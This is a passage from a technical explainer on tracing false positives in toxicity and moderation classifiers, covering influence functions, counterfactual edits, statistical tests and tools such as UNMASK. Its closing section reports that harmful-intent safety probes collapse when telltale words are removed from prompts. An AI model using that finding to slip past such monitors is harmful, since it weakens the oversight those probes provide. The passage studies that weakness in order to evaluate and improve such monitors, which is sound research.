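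To see where the formula comes from, suppose we give example z a little extra weight ε in training. In the original model, the average gradient over all the examples is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z) to it, and the parameters shift by d until the gradient is zero again, which happens when Hd + ε∇L(z) = 0. The shift is therefore d = −εH⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying it by ∇L(t) gives the change in the loss on message t.

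A training example with positive influence pushed the model towards the mistake, and one with negative influence pushed it towards the correct verdict. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the loss should change by about −influence/n. Koh and Liang checked this with logistic regression, a simple linear model, on images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 most influential training images for one misclassified digit, removed each in turn and retrained. The changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

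### A worked example

Logistic regression on word counts gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and converts the total to a probability p. Its gradient is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a safe one, and x is the list of word counts. If we ignore the Hessian, the influence becomes

influence(z, t) = −(p(t) − y(t)) · (p(z) − y(z)) · (x(t) · x(z))

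The first two factors are the model's errors on the two messages. The third is the number of words the messages share, as long as neither message repeats a word.

Suppose the model gives "What spray will kill weeds?" a probability of 0.7 and wrongly flags it. The correct label is 0, so the error is 0.7. The table shows the influence of three training messages.

| Training message | Label | Probability | Error | Shared words | Influence |
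|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'll kill you | 1 (harmful) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.14 |
| You are an idiot | 1 (harmful) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| What spray helps roses? | 0 (safe) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.28 |

The threat pushed the model towards the mistake because it shares the word "kill" with the question. The insult is also harmful, but it had no effect because it shares no words with the question. In this formula, a harmful training message can contribute to a false positive only if the two have a word in common. Threats and gardening questions share few words besides "kill", so the most influential examples tend to contain the trigger.

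The formula also explains why influence functions find wrong labels. Suppose an annotator mistakenly labelled "Frost will kill weeds" as harmful, and the model gives it a 0.6 probability of being harmful. The error is −0.4, and the message shares three words with the question, so its influence is 0.7 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.84, six times the threat's influence.

Ignoring the Hessian causes two problems. First, all shared words count equally. If the threat had read "I will kill you", the word "will" would have doubled its influence. The Hessian largely corrects this, since changing the weight of a common word affects the loss on many examples. If "will" occurs in 10% of the training messages and "kill" in 0.5%, the full formula counts "kill" roughly 20 times as much as "will" (leaving aside interactions between words).

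Second, because word counts are never negative, the short formula can never trace a false positive to a training message labelled safe. Koh and Liang found the same problem with images. Without the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, but the full formula showed that many were harmful.

### Cheaper approximations

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For BERT, which has 110 million parameters, that is about 12 quadrillion entries, so the matrix is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product s = H⁻¹∇L(t) for each wrong verdict. They start from ∇L(t) and repeatedly update the estimate with the curvature at a randomly chosen training example. The influence of each training example z is then −s · ∇L(z).

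Tracing errors with influence functions is still slow. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that scoring 10,000 training examples for a single test input took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor, even with eight of BERT's 12 layers frozen. At that speed, tracing the 118 false positives in the study by Dhara and Sheth would take about 20 hours.

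The most common shortcut is to drop the Hessian and multiply the two gradients directly. TracIn does this at several points during training and sums the results to approximate how much the training steps on example z changed the loss on message t. LESS, a method for large language models, uses only the gradients of a small add-on module and compares their directions, ignoring their lengths, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate every list. EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it one layer at a time.

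### Looking for artifacts

Han and colleagues tested influence functions on two BERT models, one that judges the sentiment of a sentence and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the 10% of training examples that influence functions ranked as most supportive of a prediction, then retrained. Confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for sentence pairs. Influence functions therefore find examples that affect predictions, at least in groups of a thousand.

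The researchers then looked for a known artifact, a misleading pattern in a dataset. Models of this kind tend to assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. For each test pair, Han and colleagues plotted every training example's influence against its word overlap and fitted a curve. A high coefficient meant that the most influential examples, whether they supported or opposed the prediction, tended to have more word overlap. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for pairs designed to have complete overlap and 0.00065 for ordinary pairs. When the researchers added a negation to the designed pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

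Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. In their results, the coefficient was almost identical (0.00328 and 0.00330) whether or not the model gave the answer that overlap would suggest. Similarly, harmful training messages that contain "kill" could be influential for a false positive because they are also short, or also contain "will". The influential examples can suggest possible causes, but the model's reaction to an edited message is much better evidence that it used one of them.

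### Finding veiled toxicity

*Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports the clearest success for moderation. Veiled toxicity is abuse that avoids obviously offensive words, such as a condescending remark or a bigoted joke. The paper studies posts that people had judged offensive but that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored no higher on average than random Reddit posts.

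They did not have Perspective's training data, so they trained a BERT model to imitate it. Its training set contained 2,000 openly offensive posts labelled toxic and 10,000 posts labelled non-toxic, of which 2,000 were veiled abuse. As expected, the model was excellent at recognizing openly offensive posts and harmless ones, but it caught only 1.2% of the veiled abuse in a test set.

The researchers then used 100 other veiled posts as probes and ranked the training posts by their average influence on the model's wrong verdicts. In one test, they corrected the labels of the abusive posts among the top 2,000, as a team would after reading them all. In another, they changed all 2,000 labels to toxic without reading the posts. The table shows how many veiled posts each ranking found and how well the retrained models performed.

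| Ranking method | Veiled posts in top 2,000 | Veiled abuse caught after correcting | Veiled abuse caught after changing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 400 | | |
| Similar embeddings | 570 | 16.9% | 29.9% |
| Training loss | 775 | 26.7% | 41.5% |
| Influence function | 806 | 28.0% | 41.7% |
| Product of gradients | 961 | 37.5% | 51.1% |

The product of gradients, which drops the Hessian, did best. With only 20 probes, it found about as many veiled posts, 962 on average. With all 2,000 veiled posts correctly labelled, the model caught 76.0%, so the method recovered about half of the possible improvement when people corrected the labels.

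Changing the labels on all 2,000 posts helped the model catch more abuse, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 12.4%, because more than half of the 2,000 were harmless. Reading the posts before changing any labels kept the rate to 2.4%, which would be well worth the effort for most services.

The full influence function barely beat the training loss, which takes almost no compute to calculate and needs no probes. The experiment was also easier than real life, since one in five posts labelled non-toxic was abusive. Han and Tsvetkov note that only a tiny fraction of ordinary social media posts are veiled abuse, so the top 2,000 posts from a real dataset would probably contain far fewer abusive ones.

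### Letting influential examples vote

*InfFeed* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) uses influential training examples to change labels automatically. It trains a model on part of the data, finds the most influential training examples for each text in another part, and gives the text the label most of them have. It then trains the model further on the revised labels. When the examples' votes were weighted, this raised BERT's macro F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) from 62.2% to 65.3% on one hate speech dataset and from 76.5% to 79.9% on another. GPT-4, without training on the task, scored 64.4% and 77.0%.

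The voting may be risky for a model with a trigger word. A harmless post that contains the trigger will tend to have harmful posts with the same word among its influential examples, and their votes could turn a correct label into a wrong one. Banerjee and colleagues report a related problem in their error analysis. When a short post gave little context, its influential examples often shared only surface features with it, such as the word "flight".

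In a safer variant, one model labels new training data, and people re-check only the texts that influence functions identify as harmful to accuracy. On the first hate speech dataset, correcting 17 labels raised accuracy from 61% to 65%, compared with 67% when people labelled everything. On the second, correcting 21 labels raised it from 74% to 75%. With test sets of 500 posts, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the second improvement could easily be due to chance.

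### Scoring words inside training examples

A list of influential training examples doesn't show what they have in common. Training-feature attribution also scores the words inside each example. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced several versions. One ranks the training texts by influence on a test prediction, takes the top and bottom 10%, finds the word in each text that contributes most to its influence, and counts which words come up most often. Another trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential texts from the least influential by their words, and reports the words with the largest weights.

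They tested these methods on IMDB film reviews, some of which contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". A model can rely on that number instead of understanding the review. To confirm that their model did this, the researchers replaced the ratings in 100 test reviews with the opposite extreme, which flipped 38% of the predictions. They then measured how often each method's top five words for a review included a number from 1 to 10.

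| Method | Rating in the top five |
|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0% |
| PMI | 20% |
| Gradient of the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similar embeddings + gradient | 84% |
| Influence + gradient | 98% |
| Similar embeddings + word classifier | 99% |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that the figure for PMI is not directly comparable, because the hybrid methods use a validation set that contains the artifact. The figures are even less comparable than this suggests, because PMI produces one list for the whole dataset, and its 20% means that one of the top five words was a number. The significance test by Gardner and colleagues scored 0%, but it put ratings in its top ten. Someone who read the top ten words on either list would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the ratings without running a model.

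The best hybrid also depends on the artifact, so a team that doesn't know what it is looking for can't tell in advance which one to trust. On sentence pairs with high word overlap, influence combined with the gradient found the pattern in only 38% of cases, compared with 72% for similar embeddings combined with the gradient.

The hate speech test was closer to a real search. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 tweets and examined tweets that it misclassified. Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obvious. Integrated gradients highlighted punctuation marks and common words like "you" and "the". After the researchers excluded words from a hate speech lexicon, training-feature attribution returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

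To check these suspected triggers, they masked each one in tweets that contained it. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of the predictions, compared with 13.6% for "you", 12.5% for "is", 10.5% for "@", 7.6% for "!", 5.0% for "trash" and 1.8% for a random word. The hybrid method had thus found the strongest trigger, "white", which integrated gradients had missed. But "white" and "trash" together form an insult, so some of their flips may reflect legitimate evidence. The punctuation marks are more convincing triggers, and integrated gradients had found most of those too.

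Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find artifacts, such as particular first names, that the researchers had planted in film reviews. Each student did three tasks, with a different method and kind of artifact in each, and could test ideas by typing new text into the model.

| Shown to the student | Artifacts identified | Average time | Times the model was run |
|---|---|---|---|
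| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes | 6.4 |
| Word scores on the test review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes | 22.1 |
| Word scores on influential training reviews | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes | 28.6 |

Most students who saw only the influential reviews gave up early. The study is too small to show with confidence which of the other two methods works better, but it is a good reason not to give moderators influential examples without highlighting anything in them.

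### Benchmarks on larger models

More recent studies test these methods on language models with billions of parameters. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), uses the methods to look for unsafe examples in a chatbot's training data. It hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranks all of them by their influence on other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also includes safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests.

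The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 or less. For comparison, the researchers also had guardrails judge the examples directly.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similar embeddings, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
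| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

The look-alikes barely affected the guardrails but greatly reduced the performance of every influence method. This is expected from the worked example, because a refusal of a toxic request uses many of the same words as a harmful answer to it. Simple embedding similarity also beat the influence methods on the largest model.

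A team that wants to remove toxic texts from a chatbot's training data should therefore use a guardrail. This doesn't help a team that wants to know why the guardrail makes mistakes, because the guardrail would misjudge the same kinds of text in its own training data. Influence methods are still useful for this, but these results suggest that their lists will contain many texts that merely resemble the failure.

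Influence methods have become faster. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small model to predict the influence rankings that a larger model's gradients would give. On one of the unsafe datasets from DATE-LM, with look-alikes, this method scored 0.646 and took about six minutes, including setup, while LESS scored 0.659 and took 80 minutes. However, the small model does much worse on kinds of text absent from its training data, so a team would have to retrain it for each new kind of traffic.

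### When common words dominate

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried standard influence functions in *IF-Guide*, which presents a method for training less toxic language models. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of web text, estimated which documents contributed most to toxic output, removed them and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

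The high-influence documents often contained common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". A web document can also have only one toxic sentence among thousands of tokens, which a single score for the whole document can easily miss. DATE-LM's unsafe examples are short and toxic throughout, which may be why influence methods did better on them.

Coalson and colleagues made three main changes:

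- **Subtracting safe text.** They calculate each document's influence on toxic text and subtract its influence on non-toxic text, which reduces the effect of words common to both.
- **Scoring tokens.** They score every token separately and select about 2% of them, starting with documents that have many high-scoring tokens.
- **Penalising instead of removing.** During training, the model loses points for assigning a high probability to the selected tokens.

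For the small model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 56.0% to 5.4%. Filtering the training data with a toxicity classifier lowered it only to 30.4%. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell from 59.3% to 8.5%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 17.8 to 23.0. The method combines better influence scores with a stronger intervention, so these results do not show how accurate the scores are on their own.

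A moderation team could use the same subtraction, taking each training example's influence on wrongly flagged messages and subtracting its influence on similar messages that the model correctly passed. In the gardening example, a threat that contains "will" would affect both groups through that word, so the word's effect would mostly cancel out, while the effect of "kill" would remain.

Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model would take 145 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or 7.5 hours with faster calculations and a smaller model in its place. The smaller models worked about as well as the full ones. A guardrail's training set is usually far smaller than a billion tokens, so computing time is less of an obstacle for moderation teams than it was in 2020.

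### How stable the scores are

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but neither is true of deep networks. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, though the estimates can still be unstable. Kachler and colleagues leave the Hessian out for this reason. When they tested DataInf, which approximates the Hessian with little computation, on the same unsafe dataset, it scored only 0.152.

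Results on simple data can also be misleading. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) deliberately mislabeled some training images and looked at the ten most harmful training examples for a misclassified test image. All ten had wrong labels when the images were handwritten digits, but only three did for chest X-rays, where some of the others were scans with odd patterns. Messages are probably more like X-rays, because they vary in many more ways than digits.

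Training is also partly random, so an example may seem influential in one run and not in another. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for this randomness with a hypothesis test. On digits with 20% wrong labels, it was better at finding the wrong labels than ordinary influence functions by 3.8% on average, but better than TracIn by only 0.05%. A team without such a test can train the model several times and keep only the examples that rank high every time.

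### What influence functions cannot find

Influence functions need the training data, which most companies keep secret. Training an imitation of the model, as Han and Tsvetkov did, is only a partial solution, because it can find texts that would improve the imitation but not the texts that caused the original model's mistakes.

These methods also need a known mistake to trace. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this the biggest caveat to their approach, because building a validation set that contains the failure is the hardest step. Clusters from slice discovery and user complaints could supply such mistakes. An alternative that requires no known mistakes is self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends it for finding mislabelled examples. In the worked example, self-influence is the squared error multiplied by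 the number of words, so it ranks messages of similar length in the same order as the training loss does.

Neither approach works well when the training labels are correct and the problem is missing data, as with the refusals in WildGuard's training data. A search for influential examples would probably return some of these refusals, but changing their labels would be wrong, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing because the model would learn the same association from thousands of others. The remedy is to add harmful responses that contain refusals, but influence functions can only score existing examples.

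## Confirming that a model depends on a suspected trigger

Word counts, attribution scores and influential training examples all produce lists of suspected triggers, but some of the listed words have no effect on the model. A team can first run a statistical test on ordinary messages to remove words listed by chance, then edit individual messages to check whether changing a remaining word changes the model's verdict. Neither test shows that the model is wrong to use the word, since an insult can pass both as easily as the name of a religion.

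### Chance findings in a long list

A statistical test usually gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the word had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. If a team tests 5,000 words and none of them affects the model, about 5% will still count as significant, which is about 250 false leads.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false leads. It ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

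pₖ ≤ (k / m) · α

and keeps the first k words. With 5,000 words and α = 0.05, a list of 50 words requires the 50th-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0005. On average, no more than 5% of the words on such a list are flukes, or two or three out of 50. A stricter correction, like the one Gardner and colleagues used, would require a p-value of 0.00001 for every word. This makes even one fluke unlikely but misses more of the weaker triggers. When every suspect will get a second test anyway, a few flukes do little harm.

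The team should also set aside some of the messages before the search and repeat the test on them. Of 250 flukes, about 12 would pass a second time, and only about six of those would show an effect in the same direction as before. The second test also gives a fairer estimate of the effect's size, because words reach the top of the first list partly by luck. However, a link that comes from the way the data was collected will appear in both sets of messages and pass both tests.

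### Comparing messages with and without the word

The simplest test of a model compares its false-positive rates on harmless messages that contain the word and harmless messages that don't. Suppose the suspected trigger is "raid". The model flags 48 of 200 harmless messages with the word (24%) and 120 of 2,000 without it (6%). The test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of messages, and p is the rate for all the messages together, here 168/2,200 = 7.6%. The result is 0.18/0.0197 = 9.1. Chance alone would almost never produce a z this large.

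But many messages that contain "raid" are about war games, and the model may be reacting to that topic rather than to the word. The table splits the same messages by topic.

| | With "raid" | Without "raid" |
|---|---|---|
| War games | 44 of 100 flagged (44%) | 44 of 100 flagged (44%) |
| Other topics | 4 of 100 flagged (4%) | 76 of 1,900 flagged (4%) |
| All messages | 48 of 200 flagged (24%) | 120 of 2,000 flagged (6%) |

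Within each topic, the word "raid" makes no difference. The overall gap arises because half the messages with "raid" are about war games, compared with 5% of the others. Splitting the messages by topic solves the problem here, but only because somebody thought of war games. In other cases the cause could be the messages' length, spelling or tone, and no team can split its data by every possible cause.

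### Editing the messages

Counterfactual edits, like the swap of "referee" for "timekeeper", avoid this problem by comparing each message with an edited version of itself. Here, "Who's up for a raid on the fridge?" might become "Who's up for a trip to the fridge?" After checking that the correct label still holds, the team runs the model on both versions and calculates the shift:

Δp = p(harmful | edited message) − p(harmful | original message)

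Suppose the average shift over 100 messages is −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, so the average is four standard errors from zero and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions of each message have the same topic, so the topic can't explain the shift.

An average score change of −0.12 could mean that every score fell by 0.12, or that a fifth of the scores fell by 0.60 and the rest stayed the same. The second case would probably cause more errors, so the team should also count how many verdicts changed.

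The choice of replacement affects what the test measures. If "assault" replaces "raid" and the score stays the same, the model may be reacting to the idea of an attack rather than to the word "raid". A neutral replacement such as "trip" removes both the word and the idea. Trying both kinds of replacement shows whether the model depends on the word or the idea.

The label check is easy for a message about a fridge but harder for an abusive one. If a comment's only abusive content is one insult, removing it makes the comment harmless, and a good model should classify it differently. Ideally, the person checking the edited message doesn't know the original label, which could influence their answer.

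### When an edit changes more than the cue

Any edit can shift a score slightly, for instance by making a sentence clumsier. To measure this shift, the team uses a neutral control. They make a similar edit elsewhere in the same messages, such as replacing a different noun. If replacing "raid" lowers the score by 0.12 and replacing other nouns lowers it by 0.02, only about 0.10 of the drop is due to "raid". Feng and colleagues used neutral sentences as a control when they tested refusal language.

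Larger problems arise when a language model does the editing. A program can swap one word for another, but removing an angry or condescending tone means rewriting the whole message, and language models change other things as they rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this with reward models, which score chatbot responses for use in training. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. When responses were rewritten to reverse their sentiment and then rewritten again to restore it, their scores did not return to the original distribution.

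Their solution is to rewrite every text twice and ignore the original's score:

effect of the cue = f(cue removed, then restored) − f(cue removed)

Suppose an angry message full of typos scores 0.60. A language model removes the anger but also fixes the typos, and the score falls to 0.30. A second rewrite restores the anger but keeps the correct spelling, and the score rises to 0.50. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.30 for anger, but 0.10 of this comes from the typos. The two rewrites differ only in anger, so comparing them gives its effect alone, which is 0.20.

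Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the cue, and they must add to the score independently of the cue. The second assumption is doubtful for moderation models. Typos might matter more in an angry message than in a calm one, and a probability that is already close to 1 can't rise much further. Using log-odds instead of probabilities partly solves the problem with probabilities near 1.

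They also point out that removing a cue from texts that have it can have a different effect from adding it to texts that don't. Removing the cue is better for explaining existing false positives, while adding it is better for predicting how the model will react when the cue turns up in new kinds of messages.

### Automating the search and the test

UNMASK, the 2026 tool by Ravuru and Srivastava, combines most of these steps:

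1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as "contains any of these words".
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The tool then removes near-duplicates, including rules that pick out mostly the same texts.
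3. The tool runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether it is linked to a label, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A rule must pass again on the 30% of examples held back for this purpose.
4. A screening test like the one for "raid" checks whether the trained model predicts the linked label too often when the pattern is present and the correct label is different.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern. The rule itself confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without seeing the original label.

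The tool counts a pattern as used by the model if removing it lowers the probability of the linked label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Writing the patterns as rules makes the checks repeatable. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked language models whether a pattern was present in a text, the best model's answers matched the rule 94% of the time, but only 85% for rules that combined several conditions.

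UNMASK was tried on CivilComments and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how many patterns remained after each stage.

| Stage | CivilComments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 1,695 | 625 |
| After removing similar descriptions | 506 | 395 |
| After checking the rules | 418 | 301 |
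| After removing rules that cover the same texts | 223 | 172 |
| Selected after the statistical tests | 10 | 10 |
| Passed screening (BERT / RoBERTa) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Confirmed by edits (BERT / RoBERTa) | 10 / 10 | 9 / 6 |

The researchers chose to keep the ten highest-scoring patterns, so the drop to ten doesn't mean that all the others failed. The screening test removed nothing, while the edits failed to confirm one pattern for BERT and four for RoBERTa. Screening alone would have suggested that both models used all ten.

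A full run on the sentence pairs cost about $10 in language model fees. The researchers also repeated the discovery stages with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, in place of GPT-4o. The repeat took about half an hour and cost $3, and its candidates included nine of the ten original patterns.

### Ten patterns in toxic comments

The next table shows how much the probability of "toxic" changed, in percentage points, when UNMASK removed each pattern from comments that contained it.

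| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
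| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Six of the patterns contain words for identity groups. They cover six of the eight groups in the CivilComments benchmark, all but "male" and "female", even though UNMASK had no identity labels. The top ten words by PMI were all insults and covered none of the groups.

UNMASK probably did better partly because one rule can cover many words. The name of one religion may be too rare or too weakly linked to toxicity to rank high, but a rule that covers several religions matches more examples. GPT-4o's training data also probably included papers about toxicity models' well-known problems with identity words, which would have made these triggers easier to find. Finding a trigger that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

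UNMASK removes all the patterns in a comment together. If a comment contains both a religious keyword and "idiot", the edit aims to remove both, and the whole fall in the score counts towards each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the sizes of the shifts as upper bounds on what each pattern contributes. In a stricter test on BERT, which removed one pattern and left the others in place, nine of the ten patterns still passed, all except interjections (p = 0.068).

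An average fall of 43 points also requires the model to have given the original comments an average probability of at least 43%, so it must have scored many of them as toxic before the edits. The experiment shows that identity words matter in such comments, but it doesn't measure how much naming a religion raises the score of a friendly comment, which a team needs to know to assess false positives. Repeating the edits on harmless comments alone would measure this.

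### Different models, different triggers

On the sentence pairs, UNMASK found patterns that researchers already knew about, such as word overlap between the two sentences. The table shows six of the ten. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is linked to a label in the data. For example, if 60% of texts with a pattern have the label and 33% of the others do, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.5, and the ratio is about 3.

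| Pattern | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average shift | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
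| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The last pattern has the strongest link to a label in the data, but the edits did not confirm that either model uses it, mainly because there were only 27 pairs. Removing it shifted the score more than removing two of the patterns that BERT does use, according to the same test. Ravuru and Srivastava correctly conclude that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a pattern, but this pattern is a poor example.

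A fairer comparison divides the average shift by its standard deviation, which gives 0.32 for this pattern and 0.28 for negation in the second sentence, which passed easily with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, but they still lean towards thinking the models don't use the pattern. Whether the models use it remains unknown until someone tests roughly 120 pairs, which would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

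The difference between the two models is better supported. The three patterns that only BERT uses had estimated effects of less than 3 points on RoBERTa in all three training runs. The first pattern's estimated effect was almost exactly zero in a typical run. The test is more likely to have missed a small effect for the other two.

RoBERTa's advantage did not carry over to toxic comments, where it relied on all ten patterns, as BERT did. So a team can't assume that a newer model no longer depends on the old one's triggers, even when both were trained on the same data. It has to test the new model too, which takes little extra work because it can reuse the same edited texts for every model.

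### A control with sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, where the strongest patterns were words like "terrible" and "superb", which are legitimate evidence of what a reviewer thought. Of the 20 patterns UNMASK selected, 13 had enough examples to test, and the tests found that BERT used none of them. The average shifts were only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on the other.

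They argue that this is the correct result, since sentiment words are what the task is about. But the edits cannot show whether the evidence a model relies on is legitimate or spurious. In CivilComments, derogatory terms are also legitimate evidence, and removing them had the largest effect.

A likelier explanation is that the film reviews contain plenty of other evidence. Reviews in the longer dataset average 231 tokens, so one that loses the word "terrible" usually still has many other signs that the reviewer hated the film. The model's predicted probability may also be so close to 0 or 1 that removing a word barely changes it, in which case log-odds would have been more sensitive. The control still shows that the tool doesn't confirm every pattern with a strong statistical link, though it covered only one training run of one model.

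### How good the edits were

The results depend on GPT-4o's edits leaving the correct label unchanged. To check this, a graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted edits, five for each pattern. The original label was still correct for 49 of 50 edited comments and 45 of 50 edited sentence pairs. The five sentence-pair failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". The reviewer also found that 98 of the 100 edits had removed the intended pattern.

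A 2% failure rate is low enough for the comments. Even if the model's probability fell by 100 points whenever the label changed, these failures would explain only 2 points of the average shift, and the smallest shift was 24. For the sentence pairs, a 10% failure rate could explain up to 10 points, and most of the confirmed shifts were between 7 and 15. The true contribution is probably much smaller, since borderline changes should move the probability only slightly. But five edits per pattern are too few to show whether the failures were concentrated in one pattern.

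An edit can also make a comment less toxic without changing its correct label. If a vicious comment becomes mildly rude, both versions may count as toxic, but a good model should be less certain about the second. Part of the 67-point fall for derogatory terms could therefore be an appropriate response to milder comments. Asking reviewers how toxic each version is, instead of only whether it is toxic, would help separate this part from the model's dependence on the terms themselves.

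UNMASK's biggest limit is that it finds only patterns that someone could write as a rule. It can count words, list items or exclamation marks, which covers some things that PMI misses. For example, when the researchers ran the discovery stages on RewardBench2, a set of chatbot responses that people had compared, the tool found that apologetic language was strongly linked to the preferred response in safety questions. A similar search might have found the link between refusals and safe labels in WildGuard's training data. But no simple rule can identify sarcasm, a condescending tone or a political topic, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the tool can't detect such patterns.

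### From reliance to error

Some patterns that a model is confirmed to depend on, such as derogatory terms, are legitimate evidence and not triggers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) calls the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In its example, a film review classifier had learned to treat both "masterpiece" and "spielberg" as signs of a positive review, but only the link with "masterpiece" is genuine, and the other is spurious. The researchers used human annotators to make this distinction.

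A team can measure how much harm a confirmed pattern does by making the same edits to real false positives and to real harmful messages that the model caught. Suppose that removing "raid" corrects 60 of 100 false positives that contain it, and changes the verdict on only 5 of 100 harmful messages. The model could then stop relying on "raid" and still catch most of those harmful messages. Now suppose that removing an insult also corrects 60 false positives, such as comments that quote abuse to criticise it, but makes the model miss 55 of 100 messages that are still harmful without the insult. Both words cause false positives, but relying on the insult also helps the model catch many harmful messages.

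### Removing telltale words from safety probes

Some safety systems use a probe instead of a separate guardrail that reads the prompt's text. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers a language model produces as it processes the prompt. Probes take little compute, and their high scores have led some researchers to conclude that language models have an internal representation of harmful intent. Removing words from prompts is a good way to test this conclusion.

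*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper, confirmed that probes on several language models depended on specific words by removing the most predictive ones. This lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words. But a probe that had only lost its evidence would score about 0.5, and a score below 0.10 means the probe ranked the harmless prompt higher in more than 90% of pairs. Removing the words must therefore have done more than hide information. Perhaps it made the harmful prompts look more like the safe training examples than the safe prompts did. Removing the words can also make a prompt harmless or meaningless, so this test needs a label check like any other. The paper's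 second test avoids this problem by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary, and it also exposed weaknesses in standard probes.

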